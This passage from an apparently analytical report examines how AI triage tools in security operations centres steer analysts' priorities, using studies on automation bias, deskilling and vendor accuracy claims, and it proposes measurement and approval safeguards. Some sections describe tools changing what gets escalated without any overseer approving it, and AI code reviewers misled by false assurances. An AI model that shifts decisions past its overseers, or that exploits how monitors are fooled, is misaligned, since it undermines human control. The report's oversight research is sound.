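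AACT still has a small version of this problem. If analysts have made no recent decisions about a category, AACT sets that category's investigation rate to zero, the same value it gives a category that analysts always dismiss. The sampling should prevent this for categories whose alerts AACT mostly closes.

Nearly all the incidents behind the wrongly closed alerts also set off other alerts that AACT classified correctly. Both exceptions stemmed from analysts mislabelling earlier alerts. AACT's safeguards don't prevent such mistakes, and its display might encourage some. Analysts see a threat score from 0 to 10 with the main reasons for it, such as how often their colleagues investigated similar alerts. An analyst who follows a wrong score adds another wrong label to the record. Turcotte and colleagues suggest giving more weight to labels on which several analysts agree, but agreement is weaker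 evidence if they all saw the same score.

Chen, Long and Wang (2026) observe in *REFINE* that an organisation's standards change. An alert about a known malicious address may need attention today and be harmless next month, once the firewall blocks the address. In their system, a language model writes the triage rules as a document, tests them on 100 past alerts, and revises them where the results differ from the analysts' decisions. A version can go into use only if it escalates every alert in the set that analysts escalated. If no version does, the alerts go to people.

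After that, people check a sample of the alerts that REFINE closed. A single missed attack or a marked drop in accuracy starts a new round of rule-writing. The accuracy check compares REFINE's judgments with the analysts', so it can't detect a drift that they share. If analysts gradually adopt REFINE's judgments, measured accuracy will rise.

| Safeguard | AACT | REFINE |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the tool's own closures out of its training data | Yes | Not described |
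| Has people check a sample of closed alerts | Yes, before closing | Yes, after closing |
| Rejects any version that misses a known attack | No, the operator chooses an acceptable miss rate | Yes, on the 100 past alerts |
| Requires a person to approve new criteria | Not described | Not described |

Chen and colleagues tested the rules on four kinds of later alerts. The rules caught every attack for three of the kinds, though one of these had only five attacks. For the fourth kind, alerts about suspicious programs running on computers, the rules caught 80.7% of attacks, missing about 12 of 60. The team acknowledges that a perfect score on past alerts doesn't guarantee one on future alerts.

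### Losing practice

When a tool closes most alerts, analysts get less practice at judging them. They may also get out of the habit of looking for threats that no tool has flagged. The best-known evidence that AI can have this effect comes from medicine.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies at four centres in Poland that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. The researchers compared only examinations done without the software, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. The share in which the 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

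A fall this large is unlikely to be chance, but its cause is disputed. The researchers compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software. The review points out that seasonal variation, a longer-term trend or a different mix of patients could also explain the fall. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, such as age and sex. They were also cautious, writing that continuous exposure to AI "might" reduce detection and that this suggested "a negative effect on endoscopist behaviour", according to HMP Global Learning Network.

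"Behaviour" may be the better word, because three months seems a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill but is long enough to start waiting for a marker on the screen. If that is what happened, the doctors lost some initiative before any ability.

A later trial in Norway found no such effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used similar software. They counted the examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

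| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their combined rate looks higher afterwards than at the start, but the difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each examination. They had neither lost skill nor learned anything lasting from the software. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, also calls that study's results reassuring.

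The Polish and Norwegian results conflict less than they seem. The Norwegian data are consistent with a true fall of up to about five percentage points among experienced doctors, and the Polish data with a fall as small as 1.6 points. A fall of three points would fit both, although the two studies counted different things. The Norwegian trial also had no separate control group, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

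The circumstances differed too. The Norwegian doctors stopped using the software altogether, whereas the Polish doctors worked without it at centres where it had become routine. A SOC could face either situation. Everyone would lose the tool in an outage, while analysts hunting for threats on an ordinary day would work without a tool they had used an hour earlier.

There may be no comparable study of security analysts. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) lists six earlier studies of AI tools and SOC practitioners, and describes none as testing how well analysts work after losing a tool. Field evidence of any kind is scarce. Ndichu and colleagues class only a small subset of their 87 core studies as evidence from real operations.

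The medical findings could understate the problem in a SOC. A doctor using the software still examines the whole colon, but an analyst never sees the alerts that a tool has closed. On the other hand, closing the same harmless alert for the hundredth time may not teach an analyst much, so losing that practice might do little harm.

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations and found that their concern moved from false alarms to missed attacks as they handed more work to language models. Over-reliance was a central concern, though it may have been more prominent because the interviewers presented it as one of five risks to discuss. Most interviewees rejected language models for core decisions such as analysing an incident. Many also felt that competition left them little choice about adopting the technology.

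A drop in unprompted investigations is a useful warning but doesn't prove that analysts have lost skill. If analysts used to start 40 searches a month on their own suspicion and now start 12, the tool may be flagging the same activity before they notice it. Giving analysts a few cases without the tool would help separate the two explanations.

### What 45 analysts asked GPT-4

The main evidence that analysts keep the initiative comes from the field study of 45 analysts at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) examined the 3,090 queries these analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024.

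In most queries, analysts asked for explanations or help with writing. They asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of all queries and 3% of the 950 queries about commands. Just seven analysts asked for verdicts on commands. Three-quarters of conversations had only two or three queries. Some analysts stopped using the model after it failed them, one after two wrong answers in a row and another after it refused a request, though the researchers couldn't interview them to confirm the reason.

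Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer evidence to recommendations and want to make the decisions themselves. The analysts they studied had a language model available at all times but rarely asked it to decide, which is evidence against the idea that people hand over their judgment as soon as they can.

But GPT-4 had no access to the SOC's systems and received only what analysts typed or pasted in. Analysts had to raise every question, so the study could hardly have detected initiative shifting to the tool. GPT-4's explanations of commands often pointed out suspicious behaviour and recommended next steps, so analysts may have received verdicts they hadn't requested. The researchers systematically classified the questions but not the answers, and they didn't compare either with the decisions that followed.

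Analysts' use also grew during the study, from fewer than 10 queries a day in the summer of 2023 to more than 30 in early 2024. The growth came from a minority of analysts. One sent about a fifth of all queries, while the 34 least active sent 18% between them. An average across all analysts could hide a few who had come to rely heavily on the model.

The *AI cybersecurity study* (2025) by CSIRO, the Australian science agency that analysed the queries, announces a follow-up using two years of data. If requests for a verdict rose well above 4% of queries in the longer record, that would be a sign of the shift that the first study didn't find.

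### Changes that no overseer approved

Priorities can also change suddenly when a tool's scoring changes. A team that sorts software flaws by EPSS may have got a different order in June 2026, when version 5 replaced version 4, even if no one there had read the announcement. Microsoft could adjust the unpublished multipliers in its incident ranking, and customers would see only that their queue had changed.

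The usual performance figures may not reveal such a change. If an update replaced ranking A, which caught ransomware and missed insider thefts, with ranking B, which did the opposite, recall would stay at 80%. The overseer would have to notice that the same alerts now appeared in a different order, then find out whether anyone had decided to change it. A change log would make this easier.

REFINE shows that one edit can greatly change which alerts a tool escalates. In one run, Chen and colleagues tested rules for alerts about the theft of stored login credentials. The initial rules caught all 8 attacks among 100 past alerts but wrongly escalated 44 harmless ones. The language model then added an exception for programs that met four conditions for being trusted. Accuracy rose from 56% to 86%, but the rules now missed two of the eight attacks. The system rejected that version and eventually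 produced one that caught all eight with 91% accuracy.

The safeguard worked here, but it can protect only against attacks that are among the 100 examples. REFINE chooses new examples from the most recent period each time it rewrites its rules. Chen and colleagues have a good reason for this, since old cases could tie the rules to standards that the organisation has abandoned. However, if nobody has caught an insider theft in the recent period, the test will contain no example of one, and a new exception that covers insider thefts could pass. The organisation would then have stopped looking for them without any overseer having considered whether it should.

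Analysts also disagree with one another, and REFINE is meant to merge their differing standards into one. If half of the analysts escalate new-country logins by senior managers and half don't, the new rules have to set a single standard for those logins. A manager would normally expect to make that decision. By contrast, people chose the change when analysts at the university SOC rewrote their assistant's instructions.

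Approval would at least be practical, because REFINE's rules are about 4,100 to 7,600 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), short enough for an overseer to read in one sitting. ACE, a rival method that keeps adding rules, produced up to 58,000 tokens in the same tests.

Requiring approval for every change would have drawbacks, though. When Chen and colleagues tested the credential-theft rules on later alerts, accuracy fell from 91% to 54%, mainly because employees and security teams had installed programs that the rules didn't cover. The rules still caught every attack, but they sent analysts many more harmless alerts. A SOC that waited a month for a committee to approve new rules would have had to handle those false alarms until then. AACT updates its counts of analysts' decisions within five minutes, so if an analyst finds that an account is compromised, the next alert about it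 can move up the queue almost at once. An overseer could not approve every one of these updates.

Many organisations lack the means to check such changes. SANS Institute (2026) surveyed 536 security and IT practitioners about AI, with sponsorship from several vendors. Of these, 76% had a role in governing their organisation's use of AI, but more than half said there were no formal audit frameworks to support that governance. Only 27% described their AI deployment as mature.

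The share of respondents reporting significant shortcomings in AI threat detection and response rose from 45% in 2025 to 63% in 2026. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* reports that active use rose from about half of practitioners to 78% over the same year. More people were therefore in a position to notice problems, so the tools didn't necessarily get worse. Two-thirds of respondents said AI guidance had misdirected them at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had done so more than twenty times.

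The survey's author, Matt Bromiley, told Help Net Security that practitioners are comfortable letting AI classify threats or prioritise vulnerabilities, but much less comfortable letting it confirm that an attack is real. However, classifying and prioritising determine which alerts reach a person, so leaving those tasks to AI also limits which attacks a person can confirm.

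## Measuring how far the tool steers decisions

The agreement rate, the share of the tool's verdicts that analysts accept, is the easiest figure for a SOC to collect, but it is a poor measure of the tool's influence. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 verdicts, 50 of them wrong, and analysts accept all 950 correct ones. The table shows what happens if they accept the wrong ones at the two miss rates in Bono's trial, 17% for analysts who didn't see the false "benign" verdict and 46% for those who did.

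| Share of wrong verdicts accepted | Errors that get through | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 8.5 | 95.9% |
| 46% | 23 | 97.3% |

The errors nearly triple while agreement rises by only 1.4 points, so a manager who aims for high agreement will prefer the team that misses more.

Vendors also report how often a tool agrees with experts. The *Charlotte AI* data sheet from CrowdStrike, a security company, advertises "over 98%" accuracy for its triage tool. A footnote defines this as the share of decisions that match those of CrowdStrike's own experts, and the company's announcement calls the same figure an agreement rate. The figure is a fair measure of overall accuracy if the experts decided without seeing the tool's verdicts, but CrowdStrike doesn't say in either document whether they did. Even a fair accuracy figure can hide missed attacks when most alerts are harmless.

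A SOC needs to know how analysts' decisions differ from the ones they would have made without the tool. Comparing teams that use a tool with teams that don't isn't enough to show this. In *Generative AI in Live Operations*, Bono, Grana and colleagues (2025) found that AI adoption was associated with improvements on four measures, such as how often teams reopened incidents, but they warn that unobserved differences prevent them from identifying the cause. For example, a team that adopts AI early may also be hiring. Randomising addresses such differences, and a SOC can do it on its own alerts.

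| Step | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shuffle the order of a few alerts | Whether position affects attention and decisions | Anything about alerts that never reach the queue |
| 2. Hide the verdict on a few others | How often the verdict changes a decision | Whether each change was for the better |
| 3. Plant known attacks with wrong labels | How often analysts catch the tool's mistakes | How often the tool makes them |
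| 4. Review closed alerts blind | How many attacks the tool closes | Attacks that set off no alert |
| 5. Count what people start themselves | Whether initiative is moving to the tool | Why it is moving |

### Shuffling the order

Random order separates the effect of an alert's position from the quality of the ranking, but a careless design makes analysts miss attacks. In the running example, suppose the software gives 50 of the day's 1,000 alerts random places in the whole queue. Those 50 contain half an attack on average. A fairly good tool would have put 0.4 of an attack among the 100 alerts that analysts read, while random placement puts only 0.05 there. The experiment would therefore cause the SOC to miss about one more attack every three days.

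Shuffling only alerts that analysts will read anyway is safer. If the SOC randomly swaps the positions of ten of the day's top 100 alerts, an attack may wait for hours, but an analyst will still read it. After 100 working days, the SOC would have 1,000 shuffled alerts, 500 in the upper half of the list and 500 in the lower. If analysts escalate about a fifth of alerts, the experiment could detect a difference in escalation rate of roughly seven percentage points between the two halves. But only about 80 of the 1,000 alerts would be attacks. If analysts recognised 95% of attacks in the upper half and 80% in the lower, the experiment would fail to detect the difference about half the time.

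Switching a tool's ranking on and off at random can show what the ranking changes. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind, covering 93,326 chest X-rays at five English hospital trusts. Software moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue on five randomly chosen weekdays out of the ten in each fortnight, according to *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*. With the ranking on, the median time until a radiologist reported on an X-ray fell from 47 to 34 hours. But the median time to a cancer diagnosis was 44 days with the ranking and 46 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, told UCLH (2026), the hospital trust that ran it, that the delay came from later steps such as scan appointments and clinic slots.

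A SOC could find the same thing. Moving the accountant's 03:12 login from place 60 to place 3 would get it read sooner, but would not protect the account any sooner if only the day manager can disable it. The SOC should therefore record when someone acts on an alert as well as when someone reads it. Randomising whole days, as the hospitals did, also avoids the problem that moving a single alert up pushes others down.

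It also helps to record which alerts analysts open separately from what they decide about them. *The Power of Rankings* used an experiment in which the travel site Expedia randomised the order of hotel offers. The order affected which offers people looked at but not what they bought once they had looked. If analysts behave the same way, which they may not, a ranking influences their decisions only by changing which alerts they open.

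### Hiding the verdict

For another random share of alerts, the software hides the verdict, confidence and summary until the analyst has decided. The SOC then compares how often decisions match the verdict when analysts see it before deciding and when they don't.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) measured how far a risk-assessment program steered a judge's decisions in a Wisconsin court. The program recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit for each of 1,891 arrests, and the judge saw the recommendation in a random half of the cases. The judge's decisions matched it 75.5% of the time when it was visible and 69.9% when it was hidden, so showing it produced a net increase in agreement of about one decision in 18. The 75.5% figure alone could make the program seem far more influential than it was. The recommendations didn't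 make the judge's decisions more accurate.

*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, finds at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions so far, so a SOC shouldn't assume that its tool steers analysts strongly. But a small average effect can hide a large effect on wrong verdicts, because most verdicts are right and analysts would have reached many of them anyway. For example, the 29-point gap in Bono's trial concerned only attacks with a false "benign" label, and an average over all verdicts would have hidden most of it.

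It is harder to find out whether the verdicts improve decisions, because some decisions prevent the outcome that would show whether they were right. Nobody learns what an arrestee who had to post bail would have done if released without it. Similarly, an analyst who disables the accountant's account never learns what the person using it would have done next. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this the selective labels problem and show that randomising partly solves it. The alerts shown with a verdict and those shown without one then contain the same share of harmless logins on average. If analysts who see the verdict leave five fewer harmless logins alone per 100 alerts, they must have blocked five more, even if nobody can tell which five. Adding the difference in thefts left alone gives the difference between the two groups' error rates, but not either rate itself. This works only if thefts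 that analysts leave alone eventually come to light.

An alert's position can also reveal a hidden verdict, since analysts will guess that the tool rated an alert in 95th place as low risk. The alerts with hidden verdicts should therefore be among the shuffled ones.

The most important thing to measure is what analysts do when the tool wrongly calls an attack benign, but ordinary alerts include too few of these cases. To distinguish reliably between miss rates of 46% and 17%, a SOC would need about 40 cases in which analysts see the tool's verdict and 40 in which it is hidden. Suppose analysts see eight attacks a day, the tool labels 5% of them benign, and the software hides a tenth of all verdicts. The hidden group would gain one case every 25 days, so collecting 40 would take nearly three years.

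### Planting attacks with wrong labels

The SOC can create the missing cases itself. It can copy an old, confirmed attack, change the names and times, attach a "benign" verdict with a plausible explanation, and put the result in the queue. It shows analysts the verdict in half of these cases and hides it in the rest. The SOC should also add some harmless alerts with a false "malicious" verdict, because otherwise an analyst who escalated everything would get a perfect score.

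Airports have run tests like this for years. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they suspect something, and a message immediately shows whether the threat was planted. A message also appears if they miss a planted threat, as Hofer and Schwaninger describe.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, is the largest study of the results. It covers 1,199,838 planted images, which appeared in about 3% of the bags that 728 screeners checked at one European airport over four years. To check whether the scores were valid, the researchers compared them with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of those items. The odds of finding one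 were nearly 1.5 times as high for a screener whose score on planted images was one standard deviation better, which corresponds to a detection rate of about 85% rather than 79%.

The planted images measured a real ability but overstated it, because screeners found a larger share of them than of the real items. Average scores also rose over the four years. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognize the images, and the data don't show which. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, so some could have stayed in use for a long time.

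Planted images can also look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images from their own airport and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems appeared in 8% of images where the system had placed the threat in a bag or suitcase, compared with 65% where it had placed the threat among loose items in a tray. The danger is that screeners learn to look for the flaws instead of the threats.

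For a SOC, this suggests building planted attacks into the history of a real account. An alert about an invented employee with no earlier logins, calendar or manager is the equivalent of the gun on the purse. Analysts who check the context, whom the test should reward, would notice at once that the alert was planted.

*Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) provides ready-made material close to the accountant's case. Its public dataset has 73 alerts about "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two distant cities too close together in time for anyone to have travelled between them. Of these alerts, 30 are real and 43 are false alarms. In one real alert, someone logs in from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. In one false alarm, the cities are Miami and London, but the Miami login comes from a traveller's phone that still connects through its home network.

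They also measured how good each alert is as a test item, using answers from 51 people. Difficulty is the share of people who classify the alert correctly, and a common target for yes-or-no questions is about 85%. Discrimination is that share among the best performers minus the share among the worst. About half of the alerts separated the two groups well. Many others were too easy, and at least one was misleading, since the weaker participants got it right more often than the stronger ones. A SOC can weed out planted cases that are too easy or misleading by trying them on a few colleagues first.

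Planting cases may change the behaviour it is meant to measure. People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, and airports use planted images partly to counter this. Analysts who see a planted attack every day may watch more closely, so the measured miss rate could be lower than the rate after a SOC stops planting them. Planted cases also need to be kept out of the tool's training data, or the tool will learn from false labels.

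### Reviewing closed alerts without the verdict

Planted cases show how analysts respond to the tool's mistakes, but not how many mistakes it makes. To estimate that, reviewers have to read a random sample of the alerts the tool has closed, mixed with some it has flagged so that the reviewers can't infer the tool's verdict.

Finding no attacks in a sample of closed alerts doesn't prove that there are none among the rest. If a share p of closed alerts are attacks, the chance that a sample of n contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n clean reviews the SOC can be 95% confident that the share is below 3/n. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 reviews. At five minutes each, which matches CrowdStrike's estimate of the time analysts need to triage an alert, the reviews would take 250 hours.

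Reviewers miss attacks too, so the real requirement is higher. The table uses the detection rates from Bono's trial.

| Reviewers | Attacks they recognise | Reviews needed | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 3,000 | 250 |
| Can't see the verdict | 83% | about 3,600 | 300 |
| Can see the verdict | 54% | about 5,600 | 460 |

Hiding the verdict saves about 160 hours here. A SOC can measure its own reviewers' detection rate by including planted attacks in the sample.

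Reviewing closed alerts can reveal missed attacks much sooner than it can show that they are rare. A fairly good tool leaves two attacks a day among 900 closed alerts, so perfect reviewers would find an average of one attack per 450 reviews, which take about 38 hours. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 closed alerts are attacks, the SOC needs about 3,000 reviews if reviewers find no attacks, or about 4,700 if they find one.

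A bound of 1 in 1,000 can also look safer than it is. With 900 closed alerts a day, it still allows almost one missed attack a day. At the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied, only about 1 in 10,000 alerts came from a successful attack, so even a tool that closed every alert would meet that bound. Showing that the alerts a tool closes there are safer than the average alert would take more than 30,000 reviews that found no attack, or more than 2,500 hours.

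A quicker way to find mistakes is to review the cases on which the tool and a person disagree. In the chest X-ray trial, experts reviewed 26,505 X-rays on which the AI and the radiologist had disagreed, and found something that needed action in 4,994 of them (19%). The trial's summary gives a higher figure, 6,750, but this appears to include 1,756 cases that nobody reviewed. Reviewing disagreements cannot find mistakes that the tool and the person both make. Of the 558 patients who turned out to have lung cancer, 33 had X-rays that both the AI and the radiologist had called normal, and those patients waited a median of 177 days for a diagnosis.

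Software agents can also agree on a wrong answer. In a second test by Tsegai and colleagues, AIDA missed one attack alert in 20. Its search had returned only the original alert, and all three of its reasoning agents accepted that incomplete evidence. Reviewing disagreements is a good way to find errors, but it would miss cases like this one, so estimating how many errors there are requires a random sample.

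### Counting what people start

The SOC can log who first raised each question. It can also count investigations that no alert prompted, responses outside the option set, and actions that analysts added to a draft. Such logging is practical, since the GPT-4 field study that Ndichu and colleagues describe logged every query.

Small monthly counts vary a lot by chance. A team that averages 12 self-started investigations a month will often have 9 or 15, so a fall from 12 to 9 means little. A fall from 40 to 12 is a real change, but the count doesn't show the reason for it.

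The alerts with hidden verdicts can help with this. Suppose analysts phone the account's owner unprompted in 10% of the cases where the tool's output is hidden and 4% of those where it is visible. Since the software chose the cases at random, a difference that persists over enough alerts must come from seeing the output. The SOC should also record what each self-started investigation found, because if managers set a target for the number of investigations, analysts can meet it with pointless searches.

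### What the averages hide

A tool can do well overall and still steer attention away from one kind of attack or one part of the organisation. The equal-recall example showed this for attack types, and the same applies to departments and data sources. Suppose a SOC has collected 1,000 confirmed attacks and sorts them by alert source.

| Source of the alert | Attacks | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
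| Software on employees' computers | 500 | 450 | 90% |
| Login records | 400 | 340 | 85% |
| Cloud storage logs | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

A tool with 80% recall can still miss nine in ten attacks on cloud storage, and few people would guess this from the overall figure. AIDA may have a similar weakness. It caught 96.9% of all attack alerts but missed all three from scanning for open services. Tsegai and colleagues draw no conclusion from so few cases, and the three may not be independent, but these misses are a good reason to test more alerts of that kind.

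Estimating recall to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 60 attacks in each group. Few SOCs will have that many real examples of a rare attack, so they have to add planted cases. A SOC that compares 20 groups should also expect about one to look unusual by chance, so it can treat an unusual result as tentative until it has checked it on new data.

Another test is to change the ranking weights slightly and see whether the order of the alerts changes. With equal weights, the accountant's login scored 65 and the engineer's copying of design files scored 60. Moving five percentage points of weight from urgency to harm narrows the gap to 63.5 against 62. Moving ten puts the copying ahead, 64 to 62. Which alert comes first therefore depends on whether urgency gets 25% or 15% of the weight, and nobody could say with confidence that 25% is the better choice.

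To test the whole queue, the SOC can take a month of old alerts, raise and lower each weight by five points, and list which alerts enter or leave each day's top 100. Some turnover near rank 100 is normal and harmless, but it matters if the alerts that move have something in common. If most of those that drop out concern the research department, a five-point adjustment determines whether anyone monitors that department. A customer who can't see the vendor's weights can change the inputs instead, for example by marking a server as critical in a test copy and seeing how far its alerts rise.

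A tool's design can matter as much as its model's weights. The five methods that Tsegai and colleagues first tried used the same model and the same logs. All five caught 32 of the 225 attack alerts and missed another 26. Whether an analyst would have seen each of the other 167, about three-quarters of the total, depended on which method the tool used, a design choice that most customers would never hear about.

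These comparisons don't delay any alerts because the software can run them on old data or in shadow mode, where it scores live cases without showing anyone the result. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that hospitals in Greater Manchester used shadow mode to compare three rules for prioritising chest X-rays before any of them affected a patient. The best rule picked out 95.9% of cancers, but the test set included only cancers visible on the X-ray. Similarly, a test on old alerts includes only attacks that set off an alert.

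### Delays, secrecy and fairness to staff

Shuffling alerts can delay an analyst's review of a real attack by most of a shift. Ten shuffled alerts a day would include 0.8 real attacks on average, and a thief with the accountant's password could take $10,000 overnight. A SOC can leave the most urgent alerts out of the experiment, but then the results won't apply to them. Some delay is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether the ranking helps, as with the chest X-rays, where ranking turned out not to speed up diagnosis.

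Testing people without their knowledge may damage their trust in the manager who arranged it. The airport's screeners knew that the system was monitoring them but not which bags contained planted images. A SOC can likewise announce the programme but keep the test cases secret. Announcing it should reduce accuracy only slightly, since analysts who know that some alerts are tests still have to treat each one as real.

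The opposite mistake is more dangerous. An analyst who has seen many planted attacks may take a real one for a drill. Buser and colleagues mention a related risk, that a screener who learns an image contains no planted threat may assume the bag is safe. The software should therefore wait until the analyst has decided before revealing that an alert was planted, but reveal it before anyone disables a real account or wakes a manager.

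The results can also harm people if managers read too much into them. European rules require extra training for airport screeners who score below a threshold, so an unlucky run of images can send a screener back to training. Buser and colleagues measured how much of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences rather than luck. With about 100 images per screener, real differences accounted for 70% of the variation, at least until average scores approached 90%. They recommend at least 80% for any result that affects an individual, which took between 159 and 324 images per screener. A SOC that plants 80 attacks across a whole team can learn a good deal about its tool, but not enough about any one analyst to justify disciplining them.

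## Limiting the tool's influence on priorities

Once a SOC has measured where its tool steers decisions, it can take some decisions back from the tool, check part of what the tool leaves out, or make analysts less dependent on the tool's verdicts. Most of these measures take up analysts' time, which the SOC bought the tool to save, so they need to be at least as useful as reading more alerts in that time.

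### Writing down what a mistake costs

A manager can first write down how bad a missed attack would be, then have an engineer calculate the threshold from that. If reading an alert costs $5, as before, the threshold is $5 divided by the loss that reading a real alert would prevent.

| Affected system | Loss prevented if the alert is real | Read if the chance of an attack is above | With time for only 100 readings |
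|---|---|---|---|
| Test server | $100 | 5% | Never |
| Ordinary account | $2,000 | 0.25% | 5% |
| Payroll account | $10,000 | 0.05% | 1% |

The thresholds in the third column would probably send analysts far more than 100 alerts a day, so in the last column the engineer has raised them all twentyfold to fit the queue. This keeps the manager's priorities, since a payroll alert still needs only a fifth of the probability required of an alert on an ordinary account. It also shows the effect of the analyst shortage in dollars. At the cut-off, reading an alert costs $5 and would prevent an expected loss of $100, and a finance director can check and dispute that argument for hiring.

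The calculation that justifies this measure needs accurate inputs, including model probabilities that are well calibrated for each kind of alert. A manager can also cheat by choosing loss figures that justify a queue the team can clear, or by leaving out losses that fall on customers. Writing the figures down doesn't prevent this, but it lets other people object to them, as they can to NIST's published criteria for software flaws.

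### Approving changes to the settings

Documenting a threshold's drawbacks has little effect if an engineer or a vendor can later change the threshold without telling anyone. A change log should record the old and new settings, who changed them and why. Few managers could judge a change recorded only as "weight of harm raised from 25% to 35%", so the log should also describe its effect on old alerts in terms they can judge, for example that it moves 12 research-department alerts a day out of the top 100 and would have caused the data theft in March to be missed.

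Nobody can approve every automatic adjustment, and delay has its own risks, so whether a change needs approval should depend on its effect. A SOC could replay last month's alerts under the new settings and require an overseer's approval if a confirmed attack drops out of the top 100 or if more than ten of each day's top 100 alerts change. Smaller changes would only go in the log.

Engineers also need to react quickly to new kinds of attack, so they may have to change an alert's priority before an overseer can approve it. Even raising a priority can hide other alerts. If analysts read only the top 100, moving one alert into that group pushes another out. Emergency changes should therefore lapse after perhaps a week unless an overseer approves them. Ordinary approvals could lapse after a year, so that somebody reconsiders each threshold even if the engineer who set it has left.

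A log of settings will miss some changes, because a tool that learns from past decisions can start ranking alerts differently while its settings stay the same. The SOC should therefore also run the same few hundred old alerts through the tool every month and compare the results. To test vendor updates this way, a customer needs a contract that guarantees advance notice and a few days' access to the old version. Even then, the test can include only attacks that somebody found. An overseer who receives 40 approval requests a week may also approve them carelessly, just as tired analysts can close alerts without checking them properly.

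### Reading some alerts at random

Suppose analysts read 100 alerts a day and pick 10 of them at random from the 900 that the tool didn't select. A fairly good tool leaves 2 attacks a day among those 900, so analysts would find one through the random sample about every 45 days on average. The tool misses about 90 attacks in that time. At $5 per alert read, finding the one attack costs $2,250.

The larger drawback is that analysts no longer read the ten alerts the tool ranked 91st to 100th. If those alerts include one attack every ten days, the SOC misses four or five attacks for each one it finds through random sampling. The SOC can expect to catch fewer attacks this way if the ranking works at all, because even the ten lowest-ranked alerts the tool selected should contain more attacks than ten drawn at random from those it rejected.

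Reading rejected alerts at random is worth doing because it shows roughly how many attacks the tool misses. After 90 days, analysts have read 900 of these alerts, as many as the tool rejects in one day, so the number of attacks they have found estimates its daily misses. If they have found two, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 7 a day. If they have found six after 250 days, the range narrows to about 0.8 to 4.7. A SOC could then distinguish a tool that misses two attacks a day from one that misses ten, but it wouldn't notice a modest decline in the tool's performance.

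Random reading offers some protection against a mistake that the tool makes repeatedly, but very little against a single wrong verdict, such as the one on the accountant's login. If an attack produces 100 alerts in a day and the tool rejects them all, ten random readings have a 69% chance of including at least one of them.

As in a blind review, the SOC should mix the random alerts in with the others so that analysts can't infer the tool's verdict.

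### Comparing two rankers

A SOC can instead split the alerts its analysts read between two tools. Suppose each tool's top 50 alerts include 7 of the day's 10 attacks. Analysts who read both lists read at most 100 alerts. If the tools' misses are independent, both tools miss a given attack 9% of the time (30% of 30%), so the two lists together include 9.1 attacks on average. A single fairly good tool finds 8 when analysts read the same number of alerts. But if both tools miss the same three attacks, the two lists include only 7, one fewer than the single tool finds, even though the SOC has paid for a second product.

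The gain therefore depends on how differently the tools are built. One might score alerts by the value of the affected system and the routes an attacker could take to it, while the other learns from forensic reports on past break-ins. Two models trained on the same analysts' closing decisions would probably miss the same kinds of attacks those analysts miss. The SOC can check this by planting the same attacks in both tools and counting how many both miss. The software-flaw rankings mostly caught different exploited flaws, which suggests that tools with different designs can find different problems.

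The SOC also needs a rule for when the tools' results conflict. Without one, people may believe the more reassuring result, as 3CX did when a clean scan contradicted SentinelOne's alerts. The safest rule is to read an alert if either tool puts it in its top 50.

### Whether a second AI reviewer is independent

A language model that checks a triage tool's work isn't an independent reviewer if the tool's conclusions influence its own. The code audits in *Trusting the Tool* show how strong this influence can be. Models tended to accept false assurances but check false alarms. The researchers gave a model the same code several times and changed only the accompanying notes from an analysis program. In the most dangerous case, the code lacked a safety check, and a false note claimed that the check was on a particular line. The model could have refuted the note by reading the code.

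Compared with true notes about the same code, these false assurances lowered the share of flaws found by 19 percentage points for the two worst-affected models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and by 11 points for a DeepSeek model. False alarms did not significantly harm any of the eleven configurations. The DeepSeek model judged repaired code correctly more often after a false alarm (79%) than after a true note (67%), apparently because the alarm directed it to the right operation, where it found the supposedly missing check.

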